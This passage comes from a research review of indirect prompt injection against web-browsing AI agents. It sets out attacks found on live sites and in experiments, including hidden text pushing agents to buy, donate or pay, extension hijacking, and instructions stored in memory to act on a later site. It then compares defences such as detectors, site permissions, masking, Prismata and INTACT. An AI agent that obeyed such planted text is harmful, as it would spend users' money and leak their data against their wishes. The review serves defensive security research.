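| Palo Alto Networks | Not stated | Twelve cases and a scam advertisement | Apparently the sites' owners | None reported |
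| Zscaler | Not stated | Two campaigns | The sites' owners | None outside its own tests |

These findings overlap. One of Palo Alto Networks' twelve cases is a website that tries to make agents buy running shoes, and Zscaler links the same site to the fake-documentation campaign it reported.

Google found 32% more malicious text in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the underlying numbers, so the increase could be from a very small base. Most of what it found seemed to be pranks or experiments by individual site authors.

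### What does the text ask for, and does any agent obey?

More than half of the 15,387 examples in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* are meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. 4,093 are meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 are meant to reveal that a visitor is an AI. Some examples have more than one purpose. Only 1,521 promote a product, a person or a source, which is roughly what the kettle seller wants, and 13 are meant to obtain secrets.

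Attackers don't need to know an agent's actions to make most of these requests, because the model only has to write something. Zou and colleagues' assumption about common actions matters more when attackers want money. In four of the cases from Palo Alto Networks, attackers wrote text to make an agent buy a subscription, donate, buy shoes or send $5,000. They evidently expected some agents to be able to open a payment page and complete a transaction.

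None of the four reports identifies a real user whose agent obeyed an attacker's instructions. Palo Alto Networks found a scam advertisement with text meant to get it past AI reviewers, but knew of no confirmed case of this working against a deployed reviewer. In the fake-documentation campaign that Zscaler reported, the site asks for payment for a bogus licence. The attacker's cryptocurrency account had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so the payments may have come from earlier scams. The site also shows its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the requested amount wouldn't prove that an agent had made it.

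Researchers have tested whether models would obey text from live sites. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it on the fake documentation with 26 models. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fake cryptocurrency site fooled none of the 26 models when they could compare it with the official site. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each judged the fake site legitimate in one of the two tests.

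*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports a larger test with a simpler task. The researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 selected examples of injected text, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes signs that the injected text was hidden, which may make it look more legitimate. Some of the low rates for the other formats are misleading because raw pages were too long for some models to process.

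These rates are much lower than many in the experimental literature, but they measure something different. Most of the injected text on live sites is crude, and 54 templates account for 95% of it, so the low rates are weak evidence of how agents would fare against a skilled attacker. The summarisation test also didn't let the models act, so it can't show whether an agent would have clicked or paid.

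### Has anyone found a condition on a URL?

None of the four reports describes text on a live site that takes effect only when the agent reaches a certain URL. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* has a category called "conditional targeting", but it covers text that explicitly addresses AI systems. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* likewise describes searching live sites for text addressed to language models. This condition excludes human readers, but every agent meets it as soon as it reads the page.

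One of the cases from Palo Alto Networks comes closer. The footer of a personal website addresses readers who work at a company and is meant to obtain a list of the company's contacts. An agent could check immediately whether it works for such a reader. Unlike the agent in Zou and colleagues' experiment, it doesn't need to remember the text until it visits another page.

These reports describe no URL conditions, but that is only weak evidence that nobody uses them. The researchers sorted text by its aim and by how its author had hidden it, and none of them reports looking for URL conditions. Someone could look for them in the existing data, since any such condition would be in the text.

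Demonstrations on products don't fill the gap either. The attack on Copilot's memory was triggered by the user's reply, not by a URL. In the closest example, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington describe a Reddit page with an instruction for an agent to post the user's bank number the next time it visits Reddit. The agent might refuse at first but obey later, after the instruction has entered its memory and is no longer connected to the page. The case is hypothetical, and they didn't test it.

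They did find that some products carry information from one site to another through memory. Near the end of the experiments, they asked Comet which animals a fictional person called Alice liked, and it combined answers from several pages it had seen earlier. This supports Zou and colleagues' premise that an agent can recall what it read on one site while working on another. But the recalled information was harmless, and the test doesn't show that Comet would store an instruction or follow it later.

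### Attackers with more control than a commenter

Most people who placed text on live sites controlled far more than a comment or a listing. A site's owner can put text in headers, hide it with the page's styling, or have a script add it after the page loads. The scam advertisement Palo Alto Networks found contained 24 injection attempts. The owners of the two sites Zscaler described also filled their pages with search terms so that agents would be more likely to find them. The kettle seller can choose words that shoppers search for, but doesn't control the rest of the page.

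Browser extensions, which are programs that users add to their browsers, can give an attacker another kind of control. Depending on its permissions, an extension may be able to read or change pages on many websites. IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company LayerX found a way for any other extension, even one with no special permissions, to send instructions to Claude's extension. The attack could expose the user's files, emails and code. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a similar danger for agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome.

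An extension without special permissions can't normally read the user's email, so its author needs the agent to do it. The attack therefore meets Iqbal's requirement that the attacker depend on the agent, even though the attacker never writes on a web page. Zou and colleagues' threat model excludes attacks on the browser, so it probably leaves this one out.

*LayerX Finds Malicious ChatGPT Extensions Hijack User Accounts* (Underhill, 2026) reports on a live campaign in which malicious extensions took over users' ChatGPT sessions. An attacker who has the session can use the account directly, so even a model that resisted all injected text would offer no protection. But these attackers first have to persuade someone to install an extension, whereas the kettle seller only needs an agent to open a listing.

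## What do defences assume about the same attacker?

Most researchers who design defences for web agents start with roughly the attacker that Zou and colleagues describe, who can write on somebody else's page but can't touch the agent itself. They disagree about which parts of the page this attacker controls, and few consider text that takes effect days later.

Defences work at different points. A detector is meant to recognise injected text before the agent acts on it. Site permissions limit where the agent can act, and controls within a page limit what it can see and press. Data-flow controls track where the agent's information came from.

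### Detectors

A detector is a separate model that checks what the agent is about to read and flags any injected text so that the agent can stop. *WAInjectBench* compares 12 detectors on 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless pieces of text, and on 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images. In its threat model, the attacker either controls the site, as its owner or by having broken into it, or is a malicious user who can only post text and pictures.

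The table shows the share of attacks that at least one detector caught. For altered product pictures, the text is the caption that the agent's software generates.

| Attack | Attacker | Caught from text | Caught from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from WASP | User | 60.7% | 100% |
| Altered product pictures | User | 40.4% with explicit instructions, 8.3% without | 28.9% from the picture, 12.0% from a screenshot |
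| Form fields from EIA | Owner | 100% with explicit instructions, 0% without | 84.1% |
| Pop-ups | Owner | 1.4% | 84.7% |
| Altered colours from WebInject | Owner | No text to check | 12.8% |

The amount of the page an attacker controls is a poor guide to how easily a detector will catch the attack. The EIA attacker owns the site, yet the detectors caught every EIA form field that contained an explicit instruction. They missed most of the pictures that an ordinary user could upload, because they relied heavily on finding words that look like an instruction.

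The high figures for images also came with many false alarms, as the image detectors together flagged 16.8% of harmless screenshots. GPT-4o alone caught 92.9% of the WASP screenshots and flagged only 0.3% of the harmless ones, so using every detector at once wasn't worth the extra false alarms.

False alarms add up on pages with many authors. The combined text detectors flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and bug reports, and the pages these came from had an average of 6.7 each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on such a page is

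$$1-(1-0.0248)^{6.717} \approx 0.155$$

An agent that stopped at every alarm would therefore abandon roughly one harmless page in six.

The detectors also generalised badly. One detector, which the researchers trained on half of the WASP texts, caught 90% of the other half but none of the text from any other attack. When they reworded the WASP texts by hand, PromptArmor, the best single text detector, caught 35.7% of them, down from 70.2%. The size of that drop is uncertain, because PromptArmor caught 60.7% of the original texts in their main results.

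In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much better results for a detector they trained specifically for web agents. It examines the user's request, the page's code and a screenshot while the agent chooses its next action, so it adds no delay. The 177,585 training examples include text placed over real pages, for instance as a banner or pop-up. They also include text inside posts, emails and product descriptions, which is where the kettle seller can write.

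Both versions of the detector caught every attack in four existing benchmarks, including WASP and EIA. During ordinary WebArena tasks, they raised false alarms at about 0.3% of steps, compared with 13.1% for an earlier detector for web agents. The low false-alarm rate is the more impressive result. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also caught all 84 WASP attacks without special training, so a perfect score on WASP no longer shows that a detector is unusually good.

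The share of attacks a defence catches means little without its rate of false alarms. On Cao and colleagues' pop-up benchmark, PromptArmor flagged 87.9% of the attacked pages but also about 88% of the harmless ones, according to a calculation from their other figures. It caught 98.8% of the WASP attacks in their tests, far more than in *WAInjectBench*, but the two studies probably gave it different amounts of text to judge.

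A detector reads the attacker's text too, so the attacker can aim text at the detector as well as the agent. Cao and colleagues added such text to the WASP attacks. Before training on similar examples, the smaller version of their detector caught 38.1% to 86.9% of these attacks, depending on where the text was added. After the training, it caught them all. They also tested the fully trained detector against an adaptive attacker who could see its reasoning and had ten attempts at each case. This attacker got past it in 3.1% to 5.6% of cases.

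In both studies, pages are judged when the agent reads them. *WAInjectBench* scores individual texts and images, and does not follow an agent through a task. Cao and colleagues' detector receives the user's request and the current page, but not records from the agent's memory, so it needs to catch the kettle seller's text on the first reading. That isn't unreasonable, because one of the six attack goals in its training data is to manipulate the agent's memory, and a detector can read a conditional instruction long before the condition holds.

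However, neither study's main experiments measure how well detectors recognise conditional text. Two of the detectors in *WAInjectBench* rely on a question with a known answer, and Chang and colleagues warn that conditional text may stay inactive in this kind of test.

### Permissions by site

Site permissions, unlike detectors, apply even when an attack goes unnoticed. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google planned to limit the agent in its browser. Its broad list of attackers includes malicious websites, third-party frames, and users who write content such as reviews.

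For each task, Chrome's design keeps one set of sites that the agent can only read and another where it can also click and type. If a shopper asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site might be read-only and a supermarket's site read-writable. A separate component approves each site without seeing any web content, so text on a page can't directly influence its decisions. The browser doesn't show the model frames from sites outside both sets.

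The first version tracked only the read-writable set, which might explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Chrome's agent could read a frame from another site. Iqbal raises the separate problem that hiding frames doesn't hide what other companies' scripts write into the site's own document.

Site permissions don't cover text that the agent reads on one site and acts on at another where it is properly allowed to act. Let $W$ be the set of sites on which the agent may act during the current task. The browser permits an action $a$ under this rule:

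$$\text{allowed}(a) \iff \text{site}(a) \in W$$

The rule depends only on where the agent acts, regardless of what led it to act. Suppose a shopper's agent reads the kettle seller's description when $W$ contains only the marketplace. A week later, the shopper asks it to find something on a forum, so $W$ contains only the forum. If the old description, retrieved from memory, leads the agent to post a favourable review there, the rule permits the post because the forum is in $W$. Every check gives the correct answer, but the agent still does something the shopper didn't ask for. The same thing can happen without memory when one task properly involves both sites.

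Zou and colleagues argue this in principle but did not run their attack against a system of site permissions. Permissions would still reduce the damage. In this example, the seller's text could not make the agent act on the shopper's bank account, because neither task's permissions include the bank's site.

Chrome also has protections that don't depend on the site. A second model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal, and it receives only a description of the action, not the page. The agent is supposed to ask the user before it completes a purchase or sends a message. Either protection might stop the unwanted review. Parker gives no success rates for any of these protections and doesn't discuss records that the agent keeps from earlier tasks.

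### Limits within a page

The kettle seller's description and the marketplace's account settings are on the same site, so a site permission applies equally to both. Three defences from 2026 make finer distinctions, each using a different method to decide which parts of a page to trust.

#### Prismata

Villa and Tan designed Prismata to give the agent only the abilities its task requires. They assume an attacker who can write user content, marketplace listings or advertisements, may guess the user's task, and can adapt to the defence.

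Prismata checks each button, link and form field in two ways. One model sees the user's task and the element's path through the page's code, and decides whether the task needs that element. Another works down the same path one level at a time and decides who wrote each part. It fixes each answer before it sees the next level, and nothing inside an untrusted section can receive more trust than the section itself. This borrows from a 1977 model of computer security in which trusted components avoid relying on less trusted data. The element $e$ then gets the more restrictive of the two results:

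$$\text{cap}(e) = \min\bigl(\text{cap}_{\text{task}}(e),\ \text{cap}_{\text{author}}(e)\bigr)$$

Prismata enforces permissions with ordinary code, which hides parts of the page from the agent and blocks clicks that the permissions don't allow. If a shopper wants a well-reviewed kettle, for example, Prismata could leave the reviews readable but disable the button that changes the account's password.

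In the main tests, which used deceptive pop-ups, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. Under attack, the agent completed 23.0% of its tasks with Prismata and 4.5% without it. When there was no attack, Prismata lowered completion from 29.9% to 26.6%. Its extra model calls raised the cost of a set of 20 tasks from about $1.11 to $1.62.

These results are better evidence about advertisers than about commenters. Villa and Tan tested user content with WASP, where only one of the 42 attacks succeeded even without the defence. Prismata blocked that attack, but a single blocked attack is weak evidence.

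Villa and Tan exclude attacks that use only the permissions the task requires. If a shopper asks for a well-reviewed kettle, the agent needs permission to read reviews and press the purchase button. A fake review that leads it to choose a worse kettle uses only those permissions. Villa and Tan consider this a problem for the model's judgement and for the platform's moderators. Their tests also cover only text, because the agent read the page as an accessibility tree.

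Prismata didn't test text that an agent had stored during an earlier task. It might still help, since it judges buttons by the current task and not by the agent's reasons for pressing them. For example, an agent that only had to read a forum wouldn't need the button that publishes a post.

#### Untrusted Content Masking

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) assumes a stronger attacker, who controls all the untrusted content on a page and can make any model that reads it output anything. The agent must therefore never read this content.

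Their defence replaces each untrusted part of the page with a labelled placeholder, such as "review". When the agent needs information from a review, it sends a question to a second, quarantined model, which reads the review and can answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a short list. The agent might ask whether a reviewer found the kettle noisy. The attacker can make the answer false, but can't use it to tell the agent to open another website.

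Nikolić and colleagues tested the defence on ten websites they built, with 100 ordinary tasks. Their agents did about as well with the masks as without them, but the median cost was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high. They then masked a real GitLab installation and tried 41 types of task. Four required free text, such as a contributor's name, which the quarantined model couldn't return. The agents regained full performance when that model could also return text the user had approved.

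Nikolić and colleagues tested the defence with 12 WASP attacks, which they strengthened because the originals no longer worked on recent models. The attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 was 17% without a defence, 8% with a warning in the system prompt and 0% with masking. The 17% is only about two of the 12 attacks. The argument for the defence depends more on its design than on this experiment.

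The design prevents the attacker's words from reaching the agent, but it doesn't ensure that the answers are true. An attacker might still make the agent choose the wrong item, such as the wrong project to invite a colleague to. Nikolić and colleagues limit the influence of any one review by giving each its own call to the quarantined model. They suggest asking the user to confirm sensitive actions, but treat false answers as a known limitation.

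The kettle seller's most obvious aim is to sell more kettles, and neither Prismata nor masking fully stops the seller from influencing the agent's choice. Both protect much better against a description that tries to change the shopper's password.

#### Can the labels be wrong?

Masking depends on someone labelling the untrusted parts correctly. Nikolić and colleagues mainly assume that an honest site owner does this, and they needed only 15 to 30 labelling rules for each of three popular sites. They argue that some trust in site owners is unavoidable and fairly safe, because half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations.

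Site owners may have a reason to mislabel their content, though. In meeting minutes on the security of agentic browsing published by W3C (2025), the web standards body, one participant objected that a publisher who doesn't want automated visitors would want to mark all its articles as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted.

If the owner provides no labels, software can remove the text from the page's code and a model can guess the labels from what remains, so injected text can't influence the guesses. In Nikolić and colleagues' tests, this method missed about 7% of the types of untrusted element on Booking.com, about 11% on GitLab and none on Reddit.

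Iqbal objects to both kinds of label. Owners can't label everything in advance because other companies' scripts keep adding to the page after it loads, and labels from a model make the defence rely on a model's judgement again, which it was meant to avoid. Iqbal also cites an experiment in which Nikolić and colleagues deliberately mislabelled one element as trusted. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a simple warning.

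The objection is sound, but the numbers support it only weakly. Twelve attacks are too few for the difference between 6% and 8% to be meaningful, and the mislabelled element was the one that contained the attacks. The experiment does show that mislabelling a single element can remove the guarantee if that element contains an attack.

#### INTACT

Iqbal's own defence, INTACT, doesn't need such labels. It records which script created or changed each element on the page, and treats everything from third parties as untrusted. While a conventional planner gives the model the whole page in one call, INTACT shows it one element at a time, together with the user's request and the operations chosen so far. The model can propose an action only on the element it is shown, so it can't follow an instruction in a paragraph to press a button elsewhere on the page.

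In tests with a model that Iqbal had told to follow injected instructions, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, against 73.1% for the conventional one. When the injected text asked for an action on an element that did not belong to the attacker, INTACT's planner proposed a click in only 8 of 545 cases, always on the attacker's own text. But when the text asked the agent to use an element that did belong to the attacker, such as an extra form field, the planner proposed a step in 132 of 546 cases. It never copied the page data that the attacker had asked for, while the conventional planner did so 345 times.

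Each attack that got through would at most lead to a request for the user's consent, so the protection depends partly on users reading these requests. The requests would be fairly rare, since INTACT would not have asked the user about any third-party element on 979 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks.

This isolation makes the agent slower and less capable. The median time to plan a task rose from 2.5 to 83 seconds, although Iqbal estimates that running some calls in parallel would reduce it to 12.5 seconds. In a model's comparison of the plans, only the conventional planner had chosen suitable elements on 3.7% of tasks. That is an optimistic measure of the lost capability, because the comparison was inconclusive for about a third of the plans and nobody carried them out. INTACT's planner also can't compare values in different elements, so it can't find the cheapest of several kettles for a shopper.

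INTACT and masking also miss content from different authors. Masking treats content as untrusted whenever the site's owner can't vouch for it, so it would hide the kettle seller's description if the marketplace labelled it correctly. INTACT would normally trust that description because it comes from the marketplace's own server. However, INTACT can identify a button that an advertiser's script has just added, which masking could miss because the marketplace may not have known about the button in time to label it.

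INTACT's threat model covers only the page on which the agent is planning. Iqbal explicitly excludes attacks that span several pages, and so excludes text that the agent reads on a marketplace and obeys on a forum.

### Controls on data flow and memory

To stop an attack that spans two sites, a defence needs some record of where the agent's information came from. Information-flow control keeps this record by attaching a label to each piece of data. Let $t(x)$ be 1 if $x$ comes only from trusted sources and 0 otherwise. Anything that the agent produces from several inputs is only as trustworthy as the least trusted of them:

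$$t\bigl(f(x_1, \dots, x_n)\bigr) = \min_i\, t(x_i)$$

A rule can then stop untrusted data from influencing sensitive actions. If the agent's decision to post a review depends partly on the kettle seller's description, the decision gets the label 0 and the harness can refuse it or ask the user. The rule depends on the description's label, so it applies even when the agent is allowed to use the forum.

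Memory can break this chain. Chang and colleagues explain that a malicious rule stored in an agent's memory may later return "as trusted guidance", even though it came from an untrusted source. In the formula's terms, the seller's description has the label 0 when the agent reads it. If the memory system saves the words without the label, the agent may retrieve them a week later as if they were its own notes, with the label 1. The defence then applies the information-flow rule correctly, but to text with the wrong label.

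Chang and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in information-flow control itself. They conclude that an agent with memory also needs controls over what it writes to memory and how it reuses what it stores. Their example is the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory.

Preserving the label would be a natural control, but it has a drawback for agents like the one Zou and colleagues studied, which stores every page word for word. Almost any record of a shopping task contains text written by a seller or reviewer, so almost every record would be untrusted as a whole. If the harness then refused all actions influenced by such records, the agent could hardly use its memory. Chang and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that untrusted sources often contain information the task requires.

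Masking could reduce this problem. If the memory stores only what the agent saw, it would store the placeholder instead of the seller's description. Nikolić and colleagues don't test this, and any text a user had approved would still enter the record.

Data-flow rules are also harder to write for web agents than for agents with purpose-built tools. A rule for an email function can forbid the use of untrusted data to set the recipient, but when an agent clicks on a web page, the harness has to work out what the click does before it can apply such a rule. Some defences for tool-using agents avoid the attacker's influence by having the agent plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted data, but Villa and Tan argue that this works poorly for browsing, where each step depends on what the last page contained.

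Nikolić and colleagues argue that marking the trusted and untrusted parts of a page would make data-flow rules possible on the web. Their experiments cover the masks and the user's approval of text, but not a full set of such rules. Chang and colleagues likewise argue for controls on memory based on how these systems work, but do not measure how well any particular control performs.

### Which of the attacker's powers did each study cover?

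The table shows whether each defence covers the three powers that Zou and colleagues grant the attacker, and whether it covers text that takes effect in a later task. "Tested" means that the experiments included these attacks, and "argued" means that only the reasoning behind the design covers them. Many of the attacks are instructions to click, type or open a page, so they assume that the attacker knows the agent's common actions. None of the studies compares attackers with and without that knowledge.

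| Defence | Attacker writes user content | Text depends on a condition | Attacker knows common actions | Text takes effect in a later task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors in *WAInjectBench* | Tested | Not tested | Tested | Out of scope, since it scores single items |
| Detector by Cao and colleagues | Tested | Not tested in the main experiments | Tested | Trained on text aimed at memory, but no later task tested |
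| Chrome's design, described by Parker | Argued | Not addressed | Argued | Not addressed |
| Prismata, by Villa and Tan | Tested, but only one attack in 42 worked without it | Argued | Tested | Not addressed |
| Masking, by Nikolić and colleagues | Tested | Argued | Tested | Not addressed |
| INTACT, by Iqbal | Apparently trusted if the site's server sends it | Argued | Tested | Out of scope, since it covers one page |
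| Information-flow control, as Chang and colleagues describe it | Argued | Not addressed separately | Not addressed | Argued to need extra controls on memory |
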